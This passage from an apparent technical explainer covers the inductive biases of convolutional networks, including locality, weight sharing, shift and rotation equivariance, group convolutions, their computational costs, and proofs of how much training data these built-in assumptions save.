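# Inductive biases of convolutional networks, their use on data other than images, and equivariance as a soft constraint

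## Inductive bias, hard constraints and soft preferences

A convolutional neural network applies the same pattern detectors to a small window at every position in its input. Researchers developed the design in the 1980s, chiefly for images and speech, and in the 2010s it became the standard tool for image recognition. People have since applied it to text, DNA, sensor readings and tables of numbers. The design assumes two things about the data. The first is locality, meaning that a small neighbourhood of the input holds enough information to compute a useful feature, as a few adjacent pixels do for the edge of an object. The second is that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. Photographs satisfy both assumptions fairly well, but many other data satisfy only one or neither.

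An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over another when both fit the training data. A designer can impose it as a hard constraint, which the network cannot break, or as a soft preference, which enough evidence will override.

### Why examples alone do not settle the answer

Learning from examples starts with inputs paired with desired outputs. A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and each setting of the weights gives one function from inputs to outputs. The set of all functions that a model can represent is its hypothesis space. Training searches that space for a function whose outputs on the examples are close to the desired ones. The aim is generalisation, which means good outputs on inputs that were not used in training.

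A small example shows why training data alone cannot determine the labels of unseen inputs. There are eight possible strips of three pixels if each pixel is black or white, so there are 2⁸ = 256 functions that label every strip yes or no. Suppose the training data cover five strips. The strip with black in the middle and on the right is labelled yes. Four others are labelled no: the all-white strip, the strip with a single black pixel in the middle, the one with a single black pixel on the right, and the one with black at both ends. The other three strips are unseen, so 2³ = 8 functions fit all five examples. For any unseen strip, four of these functions give yes and four give no.

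The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learning requires bias. A learner that allows every possible function and requires only agreement with the examples can repeat the labels in its training data, but has no grounds for labelling anything else. Gordon and desJardins, in a survey of how learning systems choose their biases, quote Mitchell's definition of bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the instances". The later no free lunch theorems show that every bias helps on some problems and hurts on others. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020) takes this to mean that no learning algorithm is completely general-purpose.

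Suppose the learner in the toy case also assumes that sliding a pattern sideways leaves its label unchanged. The strip with one black pixel on the left is a shifted copy of two strips labeled no, so it gets no. The strip with black on the left and in the middle is a shifted copy of the yes strip, so it gets yes. The all-black strip has no shifted copy within three pixels, so its label is still undetermined. Two of the eight functions remain. The two new labels depend on the assumption, so if it is false, the learner has no basis for them.

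Large data sets can also fail to determine which function a network learns. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (*Same Error, Different Function*, 2026) trained networks to forecast the volatility of S&P 500 shares, meaning how much each price will move. They combined four network designs with three optimisers (procedures that adjust the weights during training) and tested the results on 564,795 observations held back from training. Of the 66 pairwise comparisons between combinations, 59 showed no statistically detectable difference in error. Yet the networks had learned different functions. Two optimisers given the same starting weights and data order typically produced predictions that differed by 5 to 17% of the usual forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. Share prices are noisy, and in vision and language the choice of optimiser often does affect the test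 score. The lowest error in the whole comparison came from a simple linear model with hand-made weekly, monthly and quarterly averages, a bias that economists had chosen for this problem.

### Dense and convolutional layers

A neural network is made of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A unit produces one number of the new list by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and passing it through a simple non-linear function. In a dense layer, every unit connects to every unit of the layer before, and each connection has its own weight. A network made only of dense layers is called a dense network, a fully connected network or an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, describe the bias of a dense layer as very weak, because any input can interact with any other. The structure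 of a dense layer doesn't encode which pixels are adjacent. If someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, a dense network would learn from the scrambled set about as well as from the original.

In a convolutional layer, unlike a fully connected one, each unit receives input only from a small patch, and all units use the same weights (weight sharing). The layer therefore applies one small detector across the input, though in practice a layer has many detectors in parallel. Battaglia and colleagues explain that this suits natural images because nearby pixels vary together much more than distant ones do, and the statistics are mostly the same in every part of the picture.

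Other architectures build in different assumptions. A recurrent network applies the same rule at every step of a sequence. A transformer uses learned attention to exchange information between all positions, and it treats its input as an unordered collection unless the designer adds information about position.

### Invariance and equivariance

The idea that a pattern means the same everywhere has an exact form. It starts from a symmetry group, a set of reversible transformations, such as shifts or rotations, that one can combine and undo. Write *g* for one transformation in the group, *x* for an input and *f* for the function that a network computes. The function is invariant if

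f(g x) = f(x),

so that transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. It is equivariant if

f(g x) = g f(x),

so that transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way.

*From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates invariance and equivariance with the task of finding Waldo in a picture. The question "is Waldo in this picture?" needs an invariant function, since the answer stays yes if Waldo moves to the other side of the page. A map that scores every spot by its resemblance to Waldo should be equivariant, so that when Waldo moves, the peak on the map moves by the same distance. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which *g* does nothing to the output. A network can also get an invariant output from an equivariant map, for instance by keeping only the highest score and not its location.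 Many papers use the words loosely, and Battaglia and colleagues list the property of a convolutional layer as translation invariance. Strictly, the layer is equivariant to shifts, and the output becomes invariant only when a later step discards position.

Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021) point out in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* that the symmetry must belong to the task's function, whatever the inputs look like. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 when shifted across the page but becomes a 9 when turned upside down, so a digit reader should be invariant to shifts and must not be invariant to half-turns.

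Trained networks are rarely exactly equivariant. Even a convolutional layer is exactly equivariant only away from the borders of the image, because a shift can push part of the image out of the frame. The equivariance error measures this departure, based on the difference between f(g x) and g f(x).

### Two weights, equal by rule or by preference

If two weights, w₁ and w₂, have the same role at neighbouring positions, and the misfit to the training data is (w₁ − 1.0)² + (w₂ − 0.6)², then fitting the data alone would give w₁ = 1.0 and w₂ = 0.6.

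Under a hard constraint the two weights must be equal, so the hypothesis space contains no function with unequal weights. The best value is then 0.8 for both, with a misfit of 0.08. If the two positions really do behave differently, more data will not help.

A soft bias lets the weights differ but penalises the difference. The designer adds λ(w₁ − w₂)² to the misfit, where λ sets the strength of the penalty, and training minimises the sum. The weights then end up 0.4 / (1 + 2λ) apart. The gap is 0.4 when λ = 0 and shrinks to 0.08 when λ = 2, with the weights at 0.84 and 0.76. As λ grows without limit, the solution approaches the hard constraint.

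The effect of the penalty also depends on the amount of data. If the misfit is summed over examples, *n* times as much data gives it *n* times the weight relative to the penalty, and the gap becomes 0.4n / (n + 2λ). With λ = 50, the gap is about 0.004 for n = 1, 0.2 for n = 100 and 0.396 for n = 10,000. The preference therefore dominates when data are scarce and fades as they accumulate. Many training programs average the misfit instead, and then the preference fades only if the designer lowers λ.

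In the early 1990s Nowlan and Hinton, in *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, minimised a cost of the same form, data misfit plus λ times complexity, where weights counted as simple if they fell into clusters of similar values. Training determined which weights belonged together. They tested the method on detecting whether a ten-bit pattern had moved left or right, with only 100 training cases. Ordinary training got 67.3% of test cases right, and soft weight tying got up to 97.1%. They chose the task because its good solutions contain many repeated weights, so the result is weak evidence of how much the method would help on other problems.

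Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, applies the two-weight penalty to a whole dense network, penalising every weight that a convolutional network would lack and any differences between weights that it would share. Wilson calls hard constraints restriction biases and considers them unnecessary and arguably undesirable. The argument relies on simplicity bias, a preference for functions with short descriptions. Wilson measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, and uses it to derive generalisation bounds, which guarantee that error on new data exceeds training error by at most a stated amount. A practical drawback of this simple soft version is that it keeps every weight of the dense network, and a dense layer of 1,000 units on a one-megapixel grey photograph has a billion weights.

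### Where a bias can sit

Inductive bias is most visible in a network's architecture, the arrangement of its units and connections, which is also where hard constraints are usually built in. A bias can also come from a penalty on the weights. Besides the equality penalty above, the most common example is weight decay, which favours solutions with small weights by penalising large ones.

Training data can also introduce a bias. A designer who wants a classifier to ignore shifts can use data augmentation, adding shifted copies of each photograph under the same label. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) compares augmentation with a penalty and with a built-in constraint. It proves that, for networks without non-linear functions, all three have the same best solution if the augmentation covers every transformation in the group and the penalty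 grows without limit. Practical networks are non-linear and meet neither condition exactly. In the experiments by Moskalev and colleagues that prompted the proof, invariance learned from augmented data deteriorated quickly as inputs differed more from the training data, whereas networks trained with a penalty kept a low error.

The optimiser is the least obvious source of inductive bias. A common view, expressed in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), is that the architecture fixes the class of functions and the optimiser picks one from it. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the optimiser also changes what the network can effectively express, because some functions that an architecture can represent may be out of reach for a given optimiser. They trained a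 small dense network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit set in turn. With the optimiser Shampoo, the network forgot less of the earlier versions than with two more common optimisers, and its internal representations occupied fewer dimensions, even from the same starting weights. They present this as close to a thought experiment, and the evidence from share prices is on a much larger scale.

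Inductive bias also depends on how the architecture and optimiser act together. The hypothesis space of a wide enough dense network includes any function that a convolutional network can compute. But according to *Convolutional Nets*, a chapter of Princeton University course notes, standard training from random starting weights does not treat individual pixels as special, so rotating the whole data set in the abstract space of pixel values rotates the learned function with it. Such training therefore does not steer the dense network towards small shared windows.

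Battaglia and colleagues add other places to the list, including the choice of non-linear function, normalisation and the order of training examples. Work on "informed machine learning", which *The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) summarises, includes the final choice among trained models, where a person can reject one that contradicts known facts.

### Three questions for someone choosing a network

Real data may not have the exact symmetry that a hard constraint assumes, because symmetries break easily. Finzi and colleagues give the example of a pendulum, whose motion has a rotational symmetry until the wind blows. They also cite work on small photographs in which rotation-equivariant networks performed best when their later layers kept only part of the symmetry, because photographers mostly hold the camera upright. *Generator-Aligned Representation Interfaces for Diagnostic Soft Equivariance* (2026)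 adds boundary effects and incomplete observation as reasons that real data depart from exact symmetry.

Theoretical work by Petrache and Trivedi indicates that imposing the wrong level of symmetry on a network can worsen generalisation, but the right level is seldom known in advance. *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation* (2026) identifies this as a central weakness of earlier methods for relaxing the equivariance constraint, and proposes learning the level separately for each layer.

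**Is built-in structure still worthwhile at the project's scale?** Battaglia and colleagues observe that strong built-in structure was most valuable when data and computing were expensive, and that it is rational to give up some data efficiency for flexibility when both are cheap. They still argue for combining structure with flexibility. In *The Good, the Efficient and the Inductive Biases*, Romero (2024) found that building in symmetries significantly reduced the data and number of weights needed, but increased computation.

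## What a convolution assumes and how its weights enforce it

A convolutional layer is a dense layer with most of its connections removed and the rest sharing weights. These two changes are easiest to follow in a layer with six inputs and six outputs.

### From a dense layer to a convolution

Suppose the six inputs, x₀ to x₅, form a ring, so that x₅ and x₀ are neighbours and a window never runs off the end of the data. Each position also has one output. A dense layer then has 6 × 6 = 36 weights, which form a square matrix W, where W[m, n] is the weight from input n to output m.

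Locality removes connections. If each output depends only on the input at its own position and the one on either side, three entries remain in each row, which makes 6 × 3 = 18 weights. Weight sharing then makes all six windows identical. Write a for the weight on the left-hand neighbour, b for the weight on the output's own position and c for the weight on the right-hand neighbour. The matrix becomes

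```
b c 0 0 0 a
a b c 0 0 0
0 a b c 0 0
0 0 a b c 0
0 0 0 a b c
c 0 0 0 a b
```

and the layer has three weights.

The saving is much larger for images. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has three numbers (red, green and blue) at each pixel, or 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 in total. Suppose a layer turns it into 64 feature maps, or channels, of the same size, each holding the output of one detector at every position. The layer then has 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 outputs, and a dense layer needs 3,072 × 65,536 = 201,326,592 weights to compute them. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels, each output has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, and the total falls to 1,769,472. If all 1,024 positions in a feature map also use the same 27 weights, the layer needs only 64 × 27 = 1,728.

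| Layer | Ring of six | Image to 64 feature maps |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 36 | 201,326,592 |
| Local, separate weights | 18 | 1,769,472 |
| Shared weights, window as large as the input | 6 | 196,608 |
| Local, shared weights | 3 | 1,728 |

Weight sharing reduces the number of weights to learn, but not the number of multiplications. The layer with 1,728 weights applies all of them at each of 1,024 positions, so it performs 1,769,472 multiplications per image, as many as the local layer without sharing.

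### Why shift equivariance makes the weights equal

Weight sharing saves memory, and it is also the only way for a linear layer to be equivariant to shifts. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (Jespersen, 2026) proves this in a few lines.

Let T be the operation that moves every number on a ring of N positions one place along, so that (T x)[n] = x[n − 1], with positions counted round the ring. For this shift, the equivariance condition reads

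W T = T W.

Output m of T W x is the sum over n of W[m − 1, n] x[n]. Output m of W T x is the sum over n of W[m, n] x[n − 1], which is the same as the sum over n of W[m, n + 1] x[n]. The two agree for every input only if W[m − 1, n] = W[m, n + 1]. Putting n − 1 in place of n gives

W[m − 1, n − 1] = W[m, n].

A step of one row down and one column to the right therefore never changes the entry, so each diagonal of the matrix holds a single repeated value. The entry depends only on the difference m − n, and we can write it as w[m − n]. The layer then computes

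y[m] = Σₙ w[m − n] x[n],

which is the definition of a convolution with the detector w.

Mathematicians call a matrix of this kind circulant. *Discovering Transforms* (Bamieh, 2018) shows that a matrix is circulant if and only if it commutes with the one-step shift. It then commutes with longer shifts too, because they are repetitions of the one-step shift. *RotaTouille* (2025) proves the same result in a way that may be more intuitive. Any input is a sum of single spikes at different positions. Because the layer is linear, its output is the sum of its responses to those spikes. Because it is equivariant, moving a spike from position 0 to position 4 moves the response four places, so one column of the matrix determines all the others.

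The filter y[m] = x[m] − x[m − 1] illustrates translation equivariance. Its output is non-zero wherever the input steps up or down, so the input (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) gives (0, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0). Shifting the input one place to the right, to (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, −1), which is the original output shifted one place to the right.

The proof does not limit the reach of w. The layer would be just as equivariant if the detector spanned the whole ring and had six weights. Jespersen therefore treats the small window as a second, separate inductive bias. Either assumption can fail without the other, which matters when choosing a network. In a sound recording with an echo half a second after each sound, the relation between sound and echo is the same at every moment, but it spans thousands of samples, so a small window misses it. In passport photographs, the useful patterns are local,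 but the eyes are always in the upper half, so position carries information that a shared detector ignores.

Some tasks depend on absolute position. Finzi and colleagues cite work by Liu and others in which convolutional networks were extremely poor at identifying or producing locations in an image. Liu's group solved the problem by giving the layer a grid of coordinates as an extra input, so the layer can treat each location differently.

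### What depth and pooling add

One layer with a small window can only detect small patterns, so convolutional networks stack many layers. A non-linear function follows each layer and acts on every number separately. It is the same function at every position, so it also commutes with shifts. The whole stack is therefore equivariant, because each step in it is.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can influence it. With windows three pixels wide, it is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 2L + 1 after L, so it takes 16 layers for a unit to depend on the full width of a 32-pixel image. Pooling widens the receptive field faster. It replaces each small block of a feature map, commonly 2 by 2, with one number such as the block's maximum. After 2 by 2 pooling, the next convolution covers twice the distance in the original image. Two convolutions, a pooling step,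 two more convolutions, another pooling step and a final two convolutions give a receptive field of exactly 32 pixels with six convolutional layers instead of 16.

Depth also lets the network combine simple features into complex ones. A unit in the first layer can respond to an edge, a unit in the second to two edges that meet in a corner, and a unit in a much later layer to a wheel or a face. This works only if the features that matter at a large scale survive when the picture becomes coarser. Jespersen calls this premise scale separation and uses it to justify pooling. It is a third assumption, alongside locality and a constant meaning at every position. It suits photographs better than strings of digits, where the exact value of one symbol can matter as much as everything around it.

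Pooling also makes a network partly invariant to shifts. Suppose a pooling step takes the maximum over positions 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. If a strong response moves from position 2 to 3, the pooled output doesn't change, but if it moves from 3 to 4, it enters the next block. The pooled map shifts exactly with the input only when the input moves by an even number of pixels, or by a multiple of four after a second pooling step. Padding at the borders breaks the symmetry further. Only a final pooling step over the whole map removes position entirely.

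Networks leave invariance until the end because, as Cohen and Welling (2016) point out in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, a network cannot judge whether features are in the right arrangement once the features themselves are invariant. For example, two eyes and a mouth make a face only in certain relative positions, and a layer cannot check those positions if they have been discarded.

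### The same condition for other symmetries

Shifts are one symmetry group among many. To treat the others in the same way, we need a description of how each transformation acts on the numbers that enter and leave a layer. For a transformation g, let ρ_in(g) be the matrix that turns the list of inputs into the list of transformed inputs, and let ρ_out(g) do the same for the outputs. The layer is equivariant if W ρ_in(g) x = ρ_out(g) W x for every input x, and this holds only if

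ρ_out(g) W = W ρ_in(g) for every g in the group.

When both ρ matrices are shifts, this is the condition W T = T W from the proof above. In general it is a set of linear equations in the entries of W. Finzi and colleagues note that the solutions form a subspace, meaning that any sum or multiple of solutions is also a solution. A designer can therefore find a basis for the solutions once and let training adjust only the coefficients, which keeps W in the subspace. A softer design adds a path that is not confined to the subspace and penalises its use.

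The smallest example is a group with two elements, "do nothing" and "swap the two inputs". It could describe the readings from the left and right legs of a symmetrical robot. If the outputs also swap, both ρ matrices for the swap are

```
0 1
1 0
```

If W has rows (a, b) and (c, d), multiplying by the swap on the left exchanges the rows, giving (c, d) and (a, b). Multiplying on the right exchanges the columns, giving (b, a) and (d, c). The two products are equal only if c = b and d = a, so W has rows (a, b) and (b, a). W then has two independent weights instead of four, one for a leg's own reading and one for the other leg's reading.

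For a layer with a single output, the allowed weights depend on how that output should respond to the swap. If it should stay the same, as the robot's forward speed would, then ρ_out is 1, the condition becomes (a, b) = (b, a), and the output can only be a multiple of the sum of the readings. If it should change sign, as a turning force to the left or right would, then ρ_out is −1 and the output is a multiple of the difference. Finzi and colleagues stress that one robot can combine several such types, since velocities, joint angles and control forces all behave differently under a left-right reflection. The designer has to specify each type correctly, and solving the equations then gives the allowed weights.

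If the group contains every reordering of n inputs, the matrix must have one weight along the diagonal and a second weight everywhere else, however large n is. Each output is a multiple of its own input plus a multiple of the sum of the others. Jespersen shows that this layer becomes a graph neural network if the sum is restricted to neighbours in a graph and learned functions replace the fixed multiples. It becomes a transformer if every item is linked to every other, with learned attention as the strength of each link.

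### Group convolution for quarter-turns

An ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotation. If an image is turned by 90 degrees, its vertical edges become horizontal, and a detector for vertical edges stops responding to them. A shift would only have moved the response. Cohen and Welling show that convolving the turned image with a detector gives the same result as convolving the original with the detector turned the other way, and then turning the output. A network that held all four turned copies of every detector would therefore keep the full information, spread over four feature maps per detector.

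Cohen and Welling build this into the layers. Their group, which crystallographers call p4, contains every combination of a shift on the pixel grid and a rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The first layer rotates each learned detector into the four orientations and convolves the image with each copy. This gives a feature map with an extra index for orientation, so at each pixel one number might measure how strongly an upward-pointing corner is present and another might do the same for a corner pointing right. When the image rotates by 90 degrees, each of the four maps rotates with it and shifts cyclically by one place in the orientation index. The same numbers are therefore rearranged in a predictable way, as equivariance requires.

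Later layers receive maps with an orientation index, so their detectors need one too. A 3 by 3 detector now has 4 × 9 = 36 weights for each incoming feature, and turning it means turning each of its four planes and moving them round one place. The general formula for the output is

y(g) = Σₕ w(g⁻¹h) f(h),

where g and h each stand for a position together with an orientation. The quantity g⁻¹h is the position and orientation of h relative to g. On the ring the weight depended only on how far apart input and output were, and here it depends only on their relative position and relative orientation. A detector can learn, for example, that one edge lies above another at a right angle to it, and it will then respond to that combination whichever way up the combination occurs.

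They tested the idea on 62,000 handwritten digits, each rotated by a random angle, and used 10,000 of them for training. An ordinary seven-layer convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits. The same network with group convolutions and about the same number of weights misclassified 2.28%. A third version, which made its features invariant by taking the maximum over the four orientations after every layer, misclassified 3.21%. Invariance alone therefore gave most of the improvement, but discarding orientation early added almost a percentage point of error. The task suits the method unusually well, since the digits appear at every angle.

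Cohen and Welling conclude that group convolutions can also help when the data lack the full symmetry. On CIFAR-10, whose small photographs mostly show upright objects, building quarter-turns and mirror images into the convolutions reduced the error of a 44-layer network from 9.45% to 6.46%. One reason may be that small parts such as edges and corners occur at every angle even when whole objects don't.

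Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, add evidence on when to discard orientation. They built a quarter-turn version of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and trained it from scratch on nine image collections. In one version the final classifier received the four orientations separately, and in another it received a summary that was the same for all four. The first was 4.97 percentage points more accurate on average, with the same number of weights. The gap was nearly 11 points on a collection of scenes but only 0.6 on microscope slides of tissue, which have no natural way up. This suggests that much of the gain came from the classifier's use of absolute orientation, which a strictly invariant network would have to give up.

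Quarter-turns are convenient because they map a square grid of pixels exactly onto itself. A 45-degree turn does not, so a network has to estimate values between pixels and its equivariance becomes approximate, as *GC-LIF* (2026) acknowledges for its own eight-orientation networks. The choice of rotations is even narrower in three dimensions. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) notes that, apart from rotations that keep to a plane, the only finite sets of rotations closed under combination are those of the regular solids, such as the cube and the icosahedron.

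### What equivariant layers cost

Cohen and Welling described the computational overhead of their method as negligible, which is true of rotating the small detectors but not of applying all the rotated copies. An ordinary layer with K channels in, K channels out and 3 by 3 windows has 9K² weights. A quarter-turn layer with the same number of weights uses K/2 detectors, each with four planes per incoming feature, since (K/2) × (K/2) × 4 × 9 = 9K². Each detector produces four oriented maps, so the layer connects 2K maps to 2K maps and performs 36K² multiplications at every pixel, four times as many as the ordinary layer. *GC-LIF* reports a factor of about 3.95 for small networks with matched weight counts, excluding the time needed to move data in memory.

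A designer can instead keep the number of maps fixed and use fewer weights. Hölzl and colleagues did this and also split each convolution into a spatial step and a step that mixes orientations. Their network had a sixth as many weights as the standard ConvNeXt, needed 1.6 times less arithmetic and used 10% less memory during training.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flash EQ-Linear*, explain that sharing weights often fails to make a network faster because most software copies the shared weights into a full matrix and multiplies by it as if all the entries were unrelated. In the swap layer, computing ax₁ + bx₂ and bx₁ + ax₂ directly takes four multiplications. But the sum of the two outputs is (a + b)(x₁ + x₂) and their difference is (a − b)(x₁ − x₂), so two multiplications are enough to recover both. In a real layer a and b are large matrices, and the extra additions add little computation.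 Zhao and colleagues apply the same idea to quarter-turns using the Fourier transform, which in theory reduces the layer's computation by a factor of 2.67. With custom GPU code, they measured speed-ups of up to 2.1 times for a single layer and 1.7 times for a whole network, with the same outputs.

Equivariance can slow training more than inference. *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026) reports that training on a batch of 128 examples took 14.0 milliseconds for an equivariant convolutional network and 3.8 for an ordinary one. Inference took 1.42 and 0.94 milliseconds. The paper attributes the gap in training to the work of making the weights satisfy the symmetry again after every step. For dense layers there was no gap at inference, because a trained equivariant weight matrix is applied like any other matrix. The equivariant models also needed fewer passes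 through the data to reach a given accuracy, which made up for part of the extra training time.

Equivariance to all rotations in three dimensions is harder to make efficient, because the features are vectors and more complex geometric objects, which layers have to combine with a special product. According to Lippmann and Hamprecht, a naive version of this product scales with the sixth power of the angular detail in the features, and a later reformulation reduces that to the third power. *E3J* (2026) presents code that runs the full product at over 80% of the chips' memory throughput, and argues that equivariant networks have looked slow partly because engineers have put much more work into transformers.

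Design effort is harder to measure than running time. Standard components often break the symmetry without warning. Lippmann and Hamprecht give the example of ReLU, the most common non-linear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Applying ReLU to the vector (1, 1) and then rotating it by a half-turn gives (−1, −1), but rotating first and then applying ReLU gives (0, 0). Quarter-turn networks with an orientation index avoid this problem because a rotation only rearranges their numbers, but networks whose features are vectors need special non-linear functions and special normalisation. Lippmann and Hamprecht add that methods for setting initial weights and training are less standardised, that several groups have found such models hard to train at scale, and that the main bottleneck in industry is often the time people spend on development and debugging.

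Instead of using the special layers, a network can rotate each input into a standard pose and then process it with ordinary components. But a standard pose is not always well defined. In Lippmann and Hamprecht's example, a tiny dent in an almost perfect sphere determines which way the sphere should face, so moving the dent barely changes the shape but can rotate the whole input and make the output change abruptly.

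AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, uses neither approach. Rotation symmetry was left out "to simplify the machine learning architecture", and the model was trained on randomly rotated examples instead.

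## How much training data the built-in assumptions save

Designers accept the extra computation of equivariant layers mainly because the network then needs fewer training examples. A method's sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to reach a given accuracy. To prove that convolution lowers sample complexity, a theorist has to show that a convolutional network can learn some task from few examples and a dense network cannot.

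The claim about dense networks is the hard part to prove because a wide enough dense network can imitate any convolutional one, and a good enough training procedure could find the convolutional solution. The proof therefore has to cover the training procedure as well as the architecture.

### Why ordinary training needs so many examples

Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) base their proof in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* on the rotation symmetry of ordinary training mentioned in the first section. If a matrix U rotates the whole data set in the space of pixel values, a dense network learns equally well from the rotated data. Suppose the network's first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Starting from WUᵀ on the rotated data gives WUᵀUx = Wx, so all later values in the network are unchanged, and each gradient step preserves this relation.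 With Gaussian random starting weights, WUᵀ is exactly as likely as W. The argument works at any depth and width, and with momentum or weight decay.

A learning method with rotational symmetry that learns one task also learns every rotated copy of it from the same number of examples, so the examples must contain enough information to tell the copies apart.

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 inputs is non-zero, the label is its sign, and there are 400 training examples. At least 60% of test examples then have their non-zero value at a position that was zero throughout training. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to its input, so in a fully connected network the weights from those positions keep their initial values. The network gets half of these examples wrong, an error of at least 30%. A layer with one weight shared by all 1,000 positions learns the task from a single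 example.

The main theorem uses inputs of 2d independent Gaussian numbers, labeled by whether the squares of the first d sum to more than the squares of the other d. Any training method with the rotation symmetry needs on the order of d² examples, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that does not depend on d. The d² arises because the rotated copies of the task include one rule for every d × d rotation matrix, each such matrix has d(d − 1)/2 adjustable numbers, and each label supplies at most one bit. For d = 1,000, there are 499,500 adjustable numbers to determine.

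Training a dense network with Adam or AdaGrad, two popular optimisers that scale each weight's step separately, is unaffected by reordering the inputs but not by rotating them, and the proven gap between dense and convolutional networks is smaller. Li and colleagues use a strip of d pixels, all black except for two white ones, and the task is to tell whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. A dense network needs at least d/10 examples to bring its error down to 25%. For a small convolutional network that fits its training data, nine examples are enough with 99% probability, whatever d is.

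Both tasks are artificial, so the rates do not carry over to photographs. But the gap also appears when the inputs are photographs rather than Gaussian noise. When CIFAR-10 photographs were labelled by which of two colour channels had the larger sum of squares, convolutional networks with 10 channels generalised better than dense networks with up to 10,000 units per layer.

### Locality and weight sharing save data separately

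In the task with two sums of squares, the label depends on comparing the two halves of the input, whereas the label of a cat photograph usually depends on one object somewhere in the frame. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) designed a task closer to the photograph case in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*. An input consists of k patches of d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains a fixed but unknown pattern multiplied by +1 or −1, and the label is that sign. Gaussian noise of variance σ² is added to the whole input.

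The table gives the number of training examples that a dense network, a locally connected network with separate weights for each patch, and a convolutional network each need. It leaves out constants and logarithms and includes a worked case for σ² = 1.

| Network | Examples needed | 64 patches of 16 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | at least σ²k²d | 65,536 |
| Local, separate weights | at least σ²kd, at most σ²k(k + d) | 1,024 to 5,120 |
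| Local, shared weights | at most σ²(k + d) | 80 |

A dense network has to learn k patterns, one for each place where the signal can appear. Each pattern is a vector of kd numbers because the network has no information about where the patches begin and end. Learning one pattern takes about σ²kd examples, and each example contains only one of the k patterns, so the total is σ²k²d. With local connections, each pattern has only d unknown numbers, which removes one factor of k. Weight sharing removes the other, because every example then helps to train the same d weights. The convolutional bound contains k + d, although one might expect only d. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra k to their analysis of gradient descent, and suggest that efficient training may really require it.

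The result depends on favourable conditions. The networks' windows line up exactly with the patches, each input contains one signal, and the activation function suppresses small responses, which suits a weak signal in noise.

On real photographs, locality seems to matter more than weight sharing. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, Neyshabur (2020) trained matched networks on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data. With one convolutional layer followed by two dense ones, the convolutional network classified 87.1% of test images correctly, compared with 85.9% for a local version without sharing and 78.6% for a fully dense version. With eight convolutional layers, the figures were 89.8%, 86.1% and 63.6%. Sharing may have helped less partly because the training set included randomly altered copies of the images, and shifted copies give a local network some of the information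 that sharing would build in.

### What a symmetry is worth in a linear model

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) derive an exact formula for the gain in linear models in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*. Their derivation starts from the fact that averaging over a group of transformations can make any function equivariant. For each transformation in the group, the averaging procedure transforms the input, applies the function, and undoes the transformation on the output, then takes the mean of the results. The original function is the sum of this symmetric part and a remainder that averages to zero.

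If transformed inputs are as likely as the originals, the function's averaged version and the remainder are uncorrelated. If the true rule is also equivariant, the remainder cannot help to predict it. The squared error of the original function therefore exceeds that of its averaged version by exactly the mean square of the remainder. This also holds for nonlinear functions, so it covers the common practice of averaging a trained network's predictions over transformed copies of a test image. When the true rule lacks the symmetry, averaging may discard useful information in the remainder.

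In a linear model the size of the remainder is easy to calculate. Suppose d Gaussian inputs determine the outputs through an equivariant linear rule, each output carries noise of variance σ², and least squares estimates the weights from n examples. For n > d + 1, making the fitted model equivariant reduces its expected error by

σ² × (weights that the symmetry removes) / (n − d − 1).

The ring layer from the previous section has six inputs and six outputs, and shift equivariance cuts its weights from 36 to 6, a reduction of 30. With 37 examples the formula's denominator is also 30, so the gain is σ². Ordinary least squares has an expected error of 1.2σ² above the unavoidable noise, and the equivariant version has 0.2σ². With 307 examples the gain is 0.1σ². The formula counts the saving from weight sharing but not from a small window, because a small window is not a symmetry.

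A symmetry reduces test error more when it removes more weights. With 100 inputs, one output and 201 examples, invariance to flipping the sign of one input removes one weight and lowers the error by 0.01σ², while invariance to every reordering of the inputs removes 99 weights and lowers it by 0.99σ².

With fewer examples than input variables, building in the symmetry helps even without noise, because many sets of weights fit the data perfectly and least squares picks the smallest, which is generally not symmetric. With more examples than input variables and no noise, the unconstrained model finds the true rule, so the symmetry doesn't help. With noise, the gain falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

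### How locality limits what gradient descent can memorise

The separations above concern deliberately simple tasks and small networks. Practical networks usually have enough weights to memorise their training data, and the training procedure may be what stops them. In *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) study how local connections influence this effect of training.

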